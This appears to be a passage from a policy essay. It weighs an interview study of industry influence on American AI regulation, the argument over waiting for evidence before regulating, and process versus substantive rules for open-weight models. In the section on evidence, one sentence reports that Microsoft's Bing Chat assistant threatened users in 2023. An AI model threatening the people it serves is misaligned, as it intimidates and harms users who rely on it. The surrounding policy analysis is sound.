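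The interviews also have weaknesses. The researchers showed participants a list of possible channels and asked which mattered, so the totals partly reflect the list. They interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they collected opinions about influence but did not measure it. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about its influence. When they described what capture would look like, most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the danger Andreessen Horowitz had warned NTIA about.

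One interviewee cited the claim that open source drives economic growth as an example of the industry's case against regulation. Two others described how Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Neither example shows whether the arguments for openness are right, since an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Groups with no model to sell also made the growth claim to NTIA.

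Possible corporate influence on academics makes the universities' high scores harder to interpret. Interviewees worried that companies shape research by funding laboratories and supplying the computing power that large experiments need. Tran and colleagues classed commenters by institution, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a technology company still counts as a university commenter.

### Whether officials should wait for better evidence

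Tran and colleagues think businesses' low citation rate conflicts with the industry's frequent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, which they think may be a delaying tactic. They did not check whether the companies making those calls were the ones citing little. They cite *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) for the general argument.

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose, and they cite Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry money. Unprecedented disasters leave no data beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. If officials refuse to act without strong evidence, they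 will neglect the risks that companies conceal and those that nobody can yet measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited that reluctance for years by insisting that the science was unsettled.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for regulators, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

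A ban on publishing certain weights would be a substantive rule, while a duty to test a model and report the results before publishing its weights would be a process rule. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal on quarterly reports was a process rule. It would have given officials facts about unreleased models that public comments are unlikely to provide. Some of the 15 goals, such as monitoring after release and shutdown procedures, can be met only while the developer controls the model, so most of the evidence from developers of open models would have to come before release.

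Casper and colleagues directed much of their criticism at a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. They pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. The best reply is a July 2025 paper in *Science* by all 17 and three others. Its lead author, Bommasani, says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that governments should speed up the production of evidence so that a shortage of it does not paralyse them. The group wants companies to be more open about how they reduce risks, outside testers to examine models before release, and the law to protect independent researchers who test in good faith. Bommasani also acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

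This reply removes most of the disagreement about process rules, but officials must still decide when the evidence is good enough for a substantive rule, a hard question that Casper and colleagues do not resolve. According to the *Science* paper, even defining credible evidence is difficult, since health policy relies heavily on trials and economic policy accepts forecasts.

Casper and colleagues are less persuasive on costs. They call the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork "practically negligible", but the European Commission's first threshold for general-purpose models would have covered university research models. An independent risk assessment also costs far more than a registration form. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the more demanding measures, but those commitments don't lower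 the cost for a university that publishes weights and earns nothing from them.

The point about skewed evidence also applies to the benefits of open models. The benefits to a clinic or small laboratory of being able to run a model itself are as hard to measure as many of the harms, and nobody is required to report them. A threshold could spare small developers the heavier duties, but officials would need to know what those duties cost small developers, who could supply that information in a comment without citing any sources.
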